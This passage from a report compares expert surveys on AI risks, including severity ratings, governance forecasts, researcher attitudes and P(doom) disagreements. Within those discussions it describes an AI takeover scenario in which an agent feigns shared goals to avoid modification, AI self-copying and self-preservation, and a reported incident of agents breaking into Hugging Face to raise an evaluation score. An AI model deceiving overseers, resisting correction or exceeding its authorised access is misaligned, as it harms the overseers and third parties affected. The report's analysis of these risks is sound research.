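| Risk B | 10% | 15% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 3.3 |

Risk A ranks higher even though Risk B is twice as likely to be catastrophic, because the ranking is based on an average that counts every step up the researchers' scale equally. On that scale, "substantial" means 1 to 99 deaths and "catastrophic" means more than a million. Someone who cares mainly about saving lives should therefore pay more attention to the chance of catastrophe than to the average.

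Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th, near the bottom. Harm to AI systems themselves also got low ratings, but the researchers left it out of their charts because their scale measured only harm to people, institutions and the environment, and experts struggled to apply it to this risk.

The researchers also let every expert pick up to three top concerns from the whole list, whether or not they knew the subject well. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by centralization of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Overreliance came eighth. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even the most common concern was picked only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

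Experts expected pragmatic mitigations to make every risk less severe. They were most hopeful about competitive dynamics, where their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by more than half. The estimate stayed above 10% for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%), although neither was in the top five under business as usual. In their comments, experts wrote that data centres would keep using a lot of energy and that inequality has deep roots in the economy. But the researchers did not say which measures counted as pragmatic, so one expert may have imagined strict laws and another a few voluntary promises.

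### What counts as a catastrophe

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, called this "incredibly worrisome" in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), and said that risks of that size would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

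These figures look very different from LEAP's, whose median expert saw a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030. Much of the difference comes from how each study defines a catastrophe. LEAP counts only events that kill more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study counts those that cause a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or some comparable harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

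The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. At the 2025 rate, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would exceed $100 billion over five years. AI causes only part of this, but an expert who added up such losses worldwide could record a "catastrophe" without expecting any single disaster. At least one participant seems to have reasoned this way, listing the costs of scams and false information and then doubting that anyone could keep the damage from AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years.

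The definition of catastrophe may not fully explain the Delphi experts' high estimates. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 16% chance that by 2031 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was 1 million. Some of them were probably counting accumulated losses or harm to democracy. But the Delphi researchers also acknowledge that their participants are risk specialists with no record of accurate forecasting, and that such people often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

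Combining the 18 risks into one figure would also be a mistake. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The researchers warn against this calculation because the categories overlap and one disaster may lead to another. A single AI-assisted attack on a power grid might count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and governance failure. If every catastrophe also counted under dangerous capabilities, the overall chance would be 21.5%. The study doesn't show where between 21.5% and 85% the experts would put the overall chance.

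### How far the experts agreed

Besides severity, experts rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it. Their answers met the researchers' test for consensus 81% of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable".

The researchers take this to mean that experts agree about the extremes and are less sure about the middle. That is probably true, but the test exaggerates the difference. It requires more than 60% of answers to match the median exactly. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half of the answers must be 5, which is already close to the threshold, whereas a median of 3 can occur even if hardly anyone chose 3.

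Some participants changed their minds between rounds. One raised the rating for developers and companies after deciding that lawsuits over false information could hurt them more than expected. But another, who thought every group was highly vulnerable to false information, kept the same answer despite knowing that most of the panel disagreed.

The researchers did not test whether experts agreed on severity. They report that experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks without precedent, such as AI that pursues its own goals. One expert predicted that by 2030 AI could finish engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and might use this ability for sustained attacks on infrastructure. Others replied that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from human values built into it. Another round of ratings would probably not settle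 this, because the two sides disagree about what an AI system is.

### Who the experts held responsible

Experts held general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks. They considered AI users and other people affected by AI the most vulnerable, but much less responsible. They rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. Of the 14 economic sectors in the study, experts considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

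Most of the experts who explained their ratings wanted to stop problems early. A developer can add a safeguard to a model and protect everyone who uses it. Otherwise, millions of users would each have to protect themselves. One dissenter compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make blunt knives. Others put more responsibility on the organisations that deploy AI, because a hospital or bank decides what personal data to give a model and how long to keep it.

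The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of a duty to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm. An actor can have one of these without the others. A government, for example, may have a clear duty to prevent AI-assisted attacks but too few engineers to do it, and the study can't show whether experts who rated governments highly were thinking of the duty or the ability. Only nine participants came from frontier companies, so the study also includes few views from the group to which experts assigned the most responsibility.

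The experts were not confident that developers or governments would do their part. They gave competitive dynamics and governance failure each a 14–17% chance of causing a catastrophe. The researchers argue that the two problems make each other worse, because a company under pressure from rivals has reason to lobby for weaker rules.

### What the study can show about AGI

The experts rated whatever AI might exist between late 2025 and late 2030. They did not have to assume that AGI would arrive in that time, or say whether they expected it to, so the study covers both present and near-future AI. Some categories go beyond today's everyday uses. "Dangerous capabilities", for example, includes AI that can develop other AI or spread copies of itself.

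The study can't measure how much AGI would amplify risks, because it has no separate forecasts for a world with AGI and a world without it. But specialists already put cyberattacks and the concentration of power near the top of their list, and these are two of the effects AGI would be most likely to enlarge, because it would make expertise easy to copy and human labour less necessary. The panel's answers are good evidence of what people who work on AI risk would tackle first, but much weaker evidence of how likely the disasters are or what AI researchers in general believe. The researchers asked only about harm, so the experts could not record any benefits they expected.

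### Governments fall behind and laboratories gain power

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts to predict who will build and govern the most advanced AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports the results. CFR recruited respondents from its members and a network of partner institutes, and collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Of those who gave demographic details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were at least 65 years old and 1% were under 35. Most (73%) considered themselves familiar with international relations, but only 39% with the technical side of AI.

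They largely agreed that international rules would remain weak. More than 80% expected AI governance in 2035 to be closer to "fully fragmented" (each major country follows its own rules) than to "fully coherent" (there are common rules and a way to enforce them). The median answer was 29 on a scale where 100 is fully coherent.

Respondents also doubted that institutions within countries, such as courts and regulators, would keep up with AI. Only 5% thought they would. The other 95% may include people who didn't expect them to fall behind either, because the survey questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, also offered the answer "neither lagging nor keeping pace".

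According to CFR's summary, 75% of respondents expected AI to give non-state actors more leverage relative to states. Almost 70% thought AI laboratories and large technology firms would gain the most, ahead of militant groups, criminals and civil society. Respondents' main worries included these companies gaining control over their regulators and democratic backsliding, which LEAP's panel also thought more likely if AI advances fast.

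The questionnaire listed seven events and asked what each would do if it happened within three years. More than 70% of respondents said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. A similar share said the same of a binding international treaty, which would do so almost by definition. Respondents did not have to judge how likely an accident was or compare it with the other events, so their answers do not support CFR's description of an accident as, in their view, the "most likely trigger for change".

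Experts most often said that if countries agree on binding rules, it will be because of a deal between the United States and China. But 53% thought a conflict between the two would fragment governance further. On this view, the prospects for international AI rules depend heavily on US-China relations, which have little to do with AI safety.

### Few builders or many

The respondents disagreed about how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI. On a scale from "2–3 actors" to "dozens of actors", 46% were on the concentrated side and 54% on the diffused side. Only 10% were near the middle, so most seem to have held a definite view, although they also reported a good deal of uncertainty.

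Older respondents were much less likely to expect concentration.

| Age | Number of respondents | Share who expect concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% |

The two younger groups together favoured concentration by 57% to 43%, so the small overall majority for diffusion exists only because CFR's sample included so many older people.

Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to improve predictably as their size, data and computing power increase. Few can afford to build the most advanced AI if it keeps getting more expensive, but many can if someone finds a cheaper method. Respondents may also have answered differently because they pictured different things. CFR told them that what counts as the frontier changes over time, but someone who imagined dozens of countries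 with an AI as good as today's best might have chosen "diffused" even if only two could build the best AI of 2035.

Respondents agreed more about who would benefit economically. CFR reports that 68% expect AI's productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors. This figure combines two answers with different political implications. A British or Japanese worker might share in gains that go to advanced economies, but if the gains go to a few private actors, most people in rich countries would miss out too. A little more than half of the respondents chose advanced economies.

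CFR also says that 64% think poorer countries would need a fundamental change in how AI is built, towards models that require less data, energy and computing power. The closest answer in the questionnaire is only that AI becomes cheap and widely accessible. Respondents who chose it may have expected prices to fall in the ordinary way, as they did for mobile phones.

Foreign-policy experts can be pessimistic about governance and still hopeful about AI. In late 2024 the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, surveyed strategists and futurists. *Welcome to 2035* reports that 58% expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs over the next ten years, up seven percentage points from the previous survey. CFR's respondents were similarly optimistic about AI's effects on science and health care.

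CFR's survey did not ask about AGI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal, who co-directed the survey, notes that if scaling laws continue to hold, AI that surpasses people in every field could arrive within three to five years and transform geopolitics. Some respondents may have had such a system in mind for 2035 and others a better chatbot. The survey records what mostly American foreign-policy specialists expect, which is useful because they may advise governments. It can't show how their expectations would change if AGI arrived, and the respondents have no special knowledge of whether frontier AI will stay expensive.

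### An earlier reading of social life in 2040

The widest set of expert ratings on everyday life dates from autumn 2023, when Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked 328 technology experts how AI would affect about 25 areas of life by 2040. The centre also asked a representative sample of American adults many of the same questions. The table shows the percentage of each group who expected AI's effect to be more negative than positive.

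| Area | Experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 79% | 66% |
| Wealth inequality | 70% | 37% |
| Politics and elections | 67% | 51% |
| Warfare | 61% | Not asked |
| Basic human rights | 54% | 41% |
| Civility in society | 52% | 40% |
| Relationships with other people | 46% | 46% |
| Employment opportunities | 43% | 55% |

The experts were less worried than the public about jobs, but they worried about inequality almost twice as often. The experts' views on jobs and inequality are consistent if AI leaves most people in work while its owners take most of the gains. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed also expected rapid AI progress to concentrate wealth but raise unemployment only slightly.

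The experts were more hopeful about practical matters, such as shopping and transport, and about city life, which 48% expected AI to improve and 10% expected it to worsen. They tended to expect benefits where AI would make a service quicker or more convenient, and harm where it would affect how people treat one another or who has power over them.

Experts were generally more pessimistic than the public about social life, but they were no more worried about relationships. In 2026, 68.4% of LEAP's experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Opinion may have grown more negative as AI companions spread, but the surveys asked different people differently worded questions, so comparing them can't establish that.

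The centre also asked the experts three questions about AGI, which 231 of them answered. Imagining the Digital Future defined AGI as AI that can apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks and domains. The experts were almost evenly divided on whether scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI existed, with 45% calling this likely and 49% unlikely. Because only about half of the experts behind the ratings in the table expected AGI by then, those ratings can't be read as forecasts of what AGI would do.

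In another question, the experts reported how advances in AGI made them feel. Of these experts, 39% were "equally excited and concerned", 37% were more concerned, and 17% were more excited. This resembles the AI Impacts finding that most researchers see some chance of both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, but feelings are much harder to interpret than probabilities. Someone might be equally excited and concerned because they expect enormous benefits and harms, or because they expect a little of each.

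Nearly half of the experts (48%) thought it likely that AGI "could pose an existential risk to humanity" at some point. "Could" and "risk" both express only possibility, so a person who sees a 1% chance of extinction could reasonably say that AGI is very likely to pose a risk. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of the experts expected a disaster.

The centre describes the canvassing as non-scientific, and the percentages apply only to the people who answered. They are more useful for comparing areas, because the same people rated every area. Even if those people were unusually pessimistic about AI in general, privacy would probably still rank well above city life as a concern.

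### Volunteer panels that begin with AGI

Most of these surveys leave respondents to decide how capable AI will be, but a few volunteer projects ask directly about the move from narrow AI to AGI. One is Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, a survey by the futurist David Wood. He drew on interim findings from the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, and planned to send his results back to it. Under his definition, an AGI must match people at observing, predicting, planning, experimenting and learning in every field that interests them, and be at least as good as people at working out how to improve itself.

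In one question, a true conditional forecast, Wood asked for the probability that, within ten years of AGI's creation, an incident involving AI will rapidly kill at least a billion people. Participants could choose one of ten answers, ranging from "absolutely zero" to "over 90%", and explain their choice.

Their reasons cover most of the range of opinion on AGI's dangers. One participant, Simon, chose 1% because he thought an AI would need many physical bodies to kill so many people. Tony Czarnecki considered human extinction almost certain if AGI escaped control without human values, because it would compete with people for energy and resources. Jenina Bas expected people to carry out an AGI's bad decisions without questioning them, much as call-centre workers follow their scripts. She thought AGI would "merely" expand a kind of harm people already do to each other.

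A participant named Neil thought that halting AI research would increase the danger. He argued that releasing weaker systems first lets the public discover their faults while mistakes still do little harm, whereas waiting means the first powerful system arrives before anyone has learned from weaker ones. LEAP's panel mostly thought that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare. The two views are compatible if progress is slower but releases stay regular, since Neil objects to a complete stop or to secrecy.

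Wood invited anyone who thought they had useful insights to take part, and he says the survey was not meant to measure opinion. He published selected comments because he thought they would improve the public debate. The comments are a good source of arguments and show what people disagree about, but counting them would not show which view is more common.

The Millennium Project is running a study of AGI's effects on social life. It concerns "social coherence" in 2035, meaning that people share enough of a common story to feel they belong to the same humanity (Di Berardo, 2026, *Deadline extended*). The organisers distinguish coherence from sameness and compare a coherent society to an opera, whose very different parts work together. The study is open until 31 December 2026, so it has no final results yet.

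It is a "real-time" Delphi study, so participants can log in at any time, see how others are answering and revise their own answers without waiting for a new round. The organisers invite futurists, AGI researchers, philosophers and social scientists, who apply by sending a paragraph about their work. The answers will inform scenarios for workshops in different countries, and further Delphi studies will assess the strategies the workshops recommend.

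This process is meant to produce ideas for keeping societies together, and it may produce good ones. It will be a poor test of whether AGI would amplify AI's social effects, because the organisers tell participants at the start that AGI is likely to affect human relations and people's sense of reality far more than current AI does. People who doubt that AGI could exist by 2035, or that it would matter so much, have little reason to join. Even if nearly all the participants end up expecting large effects, that will be weak evidence of how many experts outside the panel expect them.

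## Why AI researchers disagree about the stakes

Two experts who give very different chances of disaster may disagree about the technology, about what counts as evidence or about which dangers matter most. Their forecasts alone don't show the reason, so several researchers have surveyed AI specialists about their attitudes and reasoning. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these surveys, with 4,260 usable responses. They avoided asking for dates or probabilities because they think such questions hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are.

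The University College London team listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, without offering payment. The list included engineers who apply AI and social scientists who study it, so it was broader than AI Impacts' list of people who had published in leading AI venues. The survey ran in June and July 2024, so its answers are more than two years old.

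O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from only 4.3% of the people they invited, so self-selection is at least as serious a concern here as in the AI Impacts surveys.

### More hopeful than the public, with similar fears

The table compares the researchers' answers with those of the British public in a 2023 government survey.

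| | Researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. From a list, both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Beyond those, researchers worried about people spending less time together, while the public worried about worse customer service.

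The 87% combines people who expect a great deal of both benefit and risk with people who expect little of either. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study by Bao and others that separates these views. It found that 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. The AI Impacts results also suggest that many researchers expect both.

Public opinion may also have changed since 2023. In a September 2026 poll of 2,100 American adults for Politico, reported by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 63% saw a real risk that AI will destroy humanity and 17% thought it almost certain. The heads of several AI companies had warned about the technology just before the poll, which may have raised these figures.

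### AGI as a goal

About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey gave no definition or date, so people who expect AGI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2300 could both agree. Researchers can also think AGI is inevitable without wanting it. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour.

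O'Donovan and colleagues also mention a survey of 475 members of an international association of AI researchers. When they had to choose, 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. The wording probably favoured that answer, because few people would openly choose an unacceptable balance.

In the London survey, people who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or loss of control as their main worry, though few did (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Believing AGI is inevitable therefore seems to go with both more enthusiasm and more fear.

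### How the 3% depends on the categories

The survey's best-known result comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, which ranked 16th. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the research programme Responsible AI UK, calls the result a "clear corrective" to media hype.

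Each share was small because there were so many categories. Here are the four most common worries and five about advanced AI or loss of control.

| Most common worries | Share | Worries about advanced AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
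| Jobs | 7.1% | Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| | | Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The five categories on the right add up to 12%, more than any single category on the left. Some answers may be counted in two of them, so 12% is an upper limit. Combining categories also raises the figure for ordinary misuse, since the team found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Researchers were therefore about twice as likely to name what people do with AI as what advanced AI might do by itself, a much smaller gap than readers might infer from the 3% figure.

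The categories also classify harms by cause, not size. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a deadly virus would count under malicious use, as would one who worried about students cheating on homework.

### Whether a few voices lead the debate

O'Donovan and colleagues claim that "a few powerful voices" dominate public discussion of AI and stress extreme promises and threats. They argue that most researchers see AI as a more "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

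The survey gives this some support. Researchers had varied worries, and most respondents thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities. Advocates do sometimes exaggerate what researchers believe. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI, cites a median view among researchers of about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". That figure comes from an AI Impacts question that also covers permanent disempowerment.

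But O'Donovan and colleagues did not measure public debate, for example by counting whom newspapers quote. They also asked respondents what worried them most, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. In AI Impacts' survey five months later, according to Portfolio, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Half of the London team's own respondents also thought AGI inevitable, which fits poorly with the "normal technology" reading.

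Since then, many more people inside the AI companies have spoken publicly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" and compared a coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Researcher Severin Field's newsletter, The Attack Surface, reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open statement, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. These employees all come from a small group of powerful companies.

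In the interviews Field led, 20 of 25 researchers called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their answers don't contradict the 3%, because the interviews were about that subject. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through their own contacts and interviewees' recommendations.

The London survey is good evidence that most researchers do not rank extinction first, but it gives little reason to believe that only a few of them think extinction could happen.

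### AI as a tool or as an agent

Among well-known experts, estimates of the risk cover almost the whole possible range. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers it close to zero. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning to find out what lies behind such differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.)

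He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share who agreed with six of the statements and the average rating in each group.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
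|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
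| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Field found that the answers tended to form two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool. They expect it to have no goals of its own, they think people could switch it off, and they want AGI sooner. Others see AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, so they want more caution.

The clusters are only tendencies. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, about a fifth or more must have held both views. That is reasonable, because a risk can deserve attention even if some people exaggerate it.

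The groups also disagree more about whether people can control AI than about its likely goals. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect AI to have a drive for self-preservation, but they were much more doubtful that people could turn off a misbehaving AI. The published averages are all consistent with a sample of only seven safety researchers, so this difference may not hold more widely.

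### Does learning the concepts make people worry?

Field also tested whether respondents knew four terms from AI safety. Alignment means getting AI to pursue what people want. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI that becomes more capable than its supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

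The share of respondents who had never heard of a concept, or had heard only its name, was 33% for alignment, 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Some machine-learning terms were unfamiliar too: 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the standard principle of training a model to make as little error as possible on its examples. Field considers this term about as specialised as scalable oversight and instrumental convergence. Only 2% did not know logistic regression, but beginners learn that method, so comparing it with safety terms exaggerates a real gap in safety knowledge. People may also know an idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected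 AI to develop a drive for self-preservation.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity was only weakly related to concern overall. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

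This weak link could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and some do so for a living. Field recruited most of his safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he took part in himself, and they presumably knew the terms. If all seven were among the roughly 25 people who knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 21%.

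Field ran a small experiment to test whether reading warnings about advanced technology changes people's opinions. Each respondent rated the statements, read one of four passages and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid account of near-term AGI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Ratings hardly changed, whichever passage people read.

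This counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the argument once. It doesn't rule out a larger effect from months of study. Field could also easily have missed a small effect, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage. AI Impacts' results also suggest that knowledge matters little, since respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or only slightly higher estimates of the risk. A better test would assign researchers at random to a long course on AI safety and compare their views a year later.

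### The case for a takeover and the case against

Interviews give a better idea of the reasoning. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them about human-level AI, which he defined as AI that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. All of them already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain their disagreements. McLean's counts are minimums, because he did not discuss every topic with everyone.

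Seven of the experts were at least partly convinced that an AI with the wrong goals might take over the world. In the usual story, someone builds a very capable agent whose goals differ somewhat from its operator's. The agent may pretend to share the operator's goals so that nobody changes it. It then seizes control to help achieve its own goals.

People often object that a computer program could not take control without a body. Adam Gleave replied that even an AI no smarter than he is could copy itself and run the copies cheaply. He guessed that no more than 100 people had built Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and asked what a thousand copies of one person could do. Doing damage is much easier than taking control, but Gleave noted that individuals have come close to conquering continents. Those conquerors had armies of willing followers, though, and an AI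 would have to recruit people or do without them.

Two of the experts rejected the story. One of them, Alex Turner, objected that it treats AI as a genie that takes every wish too literally, whereas language models usually understand what people mean. He still thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a person ordered it. For example, North Korea might tell an AI to kill everyone in the United States and hide who was responsible.

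A recent incident has weakened part of this argument. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in what Axios calls an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents do not seem to have misunderstood the task, which fits Turner's view of language models, but they did harm that nobody had asked for. Although the incident was far from a takeover, it shows that an AI can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

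### Disasters without a takeover

Some of McLean's experts worried more about who would control AI than about AI taking over. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%. Most people can earn something by working, which limits how poor the average person can get. If AI did everything better, that limit might disappear. She therefore supports open-source AI, which anyone can run. LeCun, who dismisses the risk of a takeover, told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

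Another expert considered the misuse of open-source AI a threat to humanity's existence. So people who agree that AGI would raise the stakes can want opposite policies, because open-sourcing AI spreads power, including to dangerous people.

Gillian Hadfield worried that AI could undermine trust in institutions. Banks, courts and markets depend on people expecting one another to follow rules. If AI systems became part of these institutions and did not reliably follow the rules, people might stop using them, much as depositors empty their accounts when they doubt a bank. Daniel Filan imagined people ending up somewhat like apes today, living safely in a reserve, for which he suggested Australia, while AI ran the rest of the world.

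Neither outcome requires an AI to seize power suddenly, so arguments that a takeover is unlikely do little to address these fears. The fears also make opinions harder to compare, because someone who rejects the takeover scenario may give a low chance of AI-caused extinction and still expect AGI to do enormous harm.

### What would count as evidence

The experts also disagreed about the burden of proof. Holly Elmore told McLean that she assumes AI could cause problems unless she knows why it couldn't. Some of Field's respondents took the opposite view after reading the passages. One complained that there was "no evidence", only dramatic storytelling, and another said that nobody can predict the future from a trend on a graph.

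Field relates this to a distinction drawn by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Some people start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, but they may miss a danger that appears only when AI becomes much more capable. Others reason about very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible with today's AI, though they may describe a system that nobody will ever build.

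Much also depends on whether today's methods can produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought so, though the safety researchers among them were considerably more likely to agree than the academics. Seven of McLean's experts expected the first human-level AI to resemble a larger, improved language model, and four expected something quite different. Gleave pointed out that developers might run out of training data before they reach AGI. Filan recalled that when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, many people expected the first general AI to resemble it. He thought people might now be making the same mistake about language models.

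Some of the apparent disagreement about the stakes is about timing. Someone who thinks AGI needs an unknown breakthrough has less reason to worry about it now, even if they expect it to transform society eventually. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

### Optimism and alarm in October 2026

In the newest survey, a small one by Cybernews, nearly half of the researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. But Playtech reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that AI able to improve itself will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

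Since 48.5% gave the hopeful answer and 63.7% the worried one, more than one respondent in ten must have given both. The answers are compatible because one concerns the long run and the other the next five years, and because a risk can be major without being likely. More than half the researchers wanted frontier AI development to slow down (39.2%) or pause (15.7%).

When asked to choose the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose human misuse of AI, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose AI that pursues unintended goals. The last figure is well above 12%, the most that the London survey's categories allow. Researchers may have grown more worried since 2024, but they are also more likely to pick a danger from a short list than to think of it themselves.

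Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more. About half as many thought the main danger was AI with the wrong goals, so many of those who see a real chance of catastrophe must worry more about human misuse or damage to institutions over the next decade.

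## How the studies compare and how far their forecasts can be trusted

The table compares seven of the main studies, including one not yet discussed in this report. That study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another from June to October 2022.

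| Study | People asked | When | AI assumed | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2,778 authors of AI papers | 2023 | HLMI exists at some point | 68.3% think good long-run outcomes more likely than bad | 57.8% see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |
| LEAP | About 340 experts (in 2025), plus superforecasters and the public | May–July 2026 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | Rapid progress means 1.1 million fewer deaths a year from three diseases in 2050 | Chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 is 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid |
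| Economic forecasts | 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters, 401 members of the public | October 2025–February 2026 | Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | US growth in 2050 is 2.0% with slow progress, 3.5% with rapid | Richest tenth hold 73.1% of wealth with slow progress, 80% with rapid |
| Delphi study of AI risks | 272 specialists | September–November 2025 | Whatever exists by late 2030 | Not asked | 18 of 24 risks have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe |
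| University College London survey | 4,260 AI researchers | June–July 2024 | None | 87% say benefits outweigh or equal risks | 9% say risks outweigh benefits |
| CFR survey | 362 foreign-policy experts | April–June 2026 | Whatever exists in 2035 | Optimism about science and health care | Over 80% expect fragmented governance |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 experts and superforecasters | June–October 2022 | None for most questions | Not the subject | Chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, is 6% (experts) or 1% (superforecasters) |

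Only LEAP and the economic study compare slow with rapid AI progress. In both, forecasters expect rapid progress to bring larger benefits and larger harms, with a few exceptions such as life satisfaction. The other surveys' results are compatible with this but can't confirm it. When researchers asked about a range of dangers, respondents generally worried more about what people will do with AI than about AI acting on its own.

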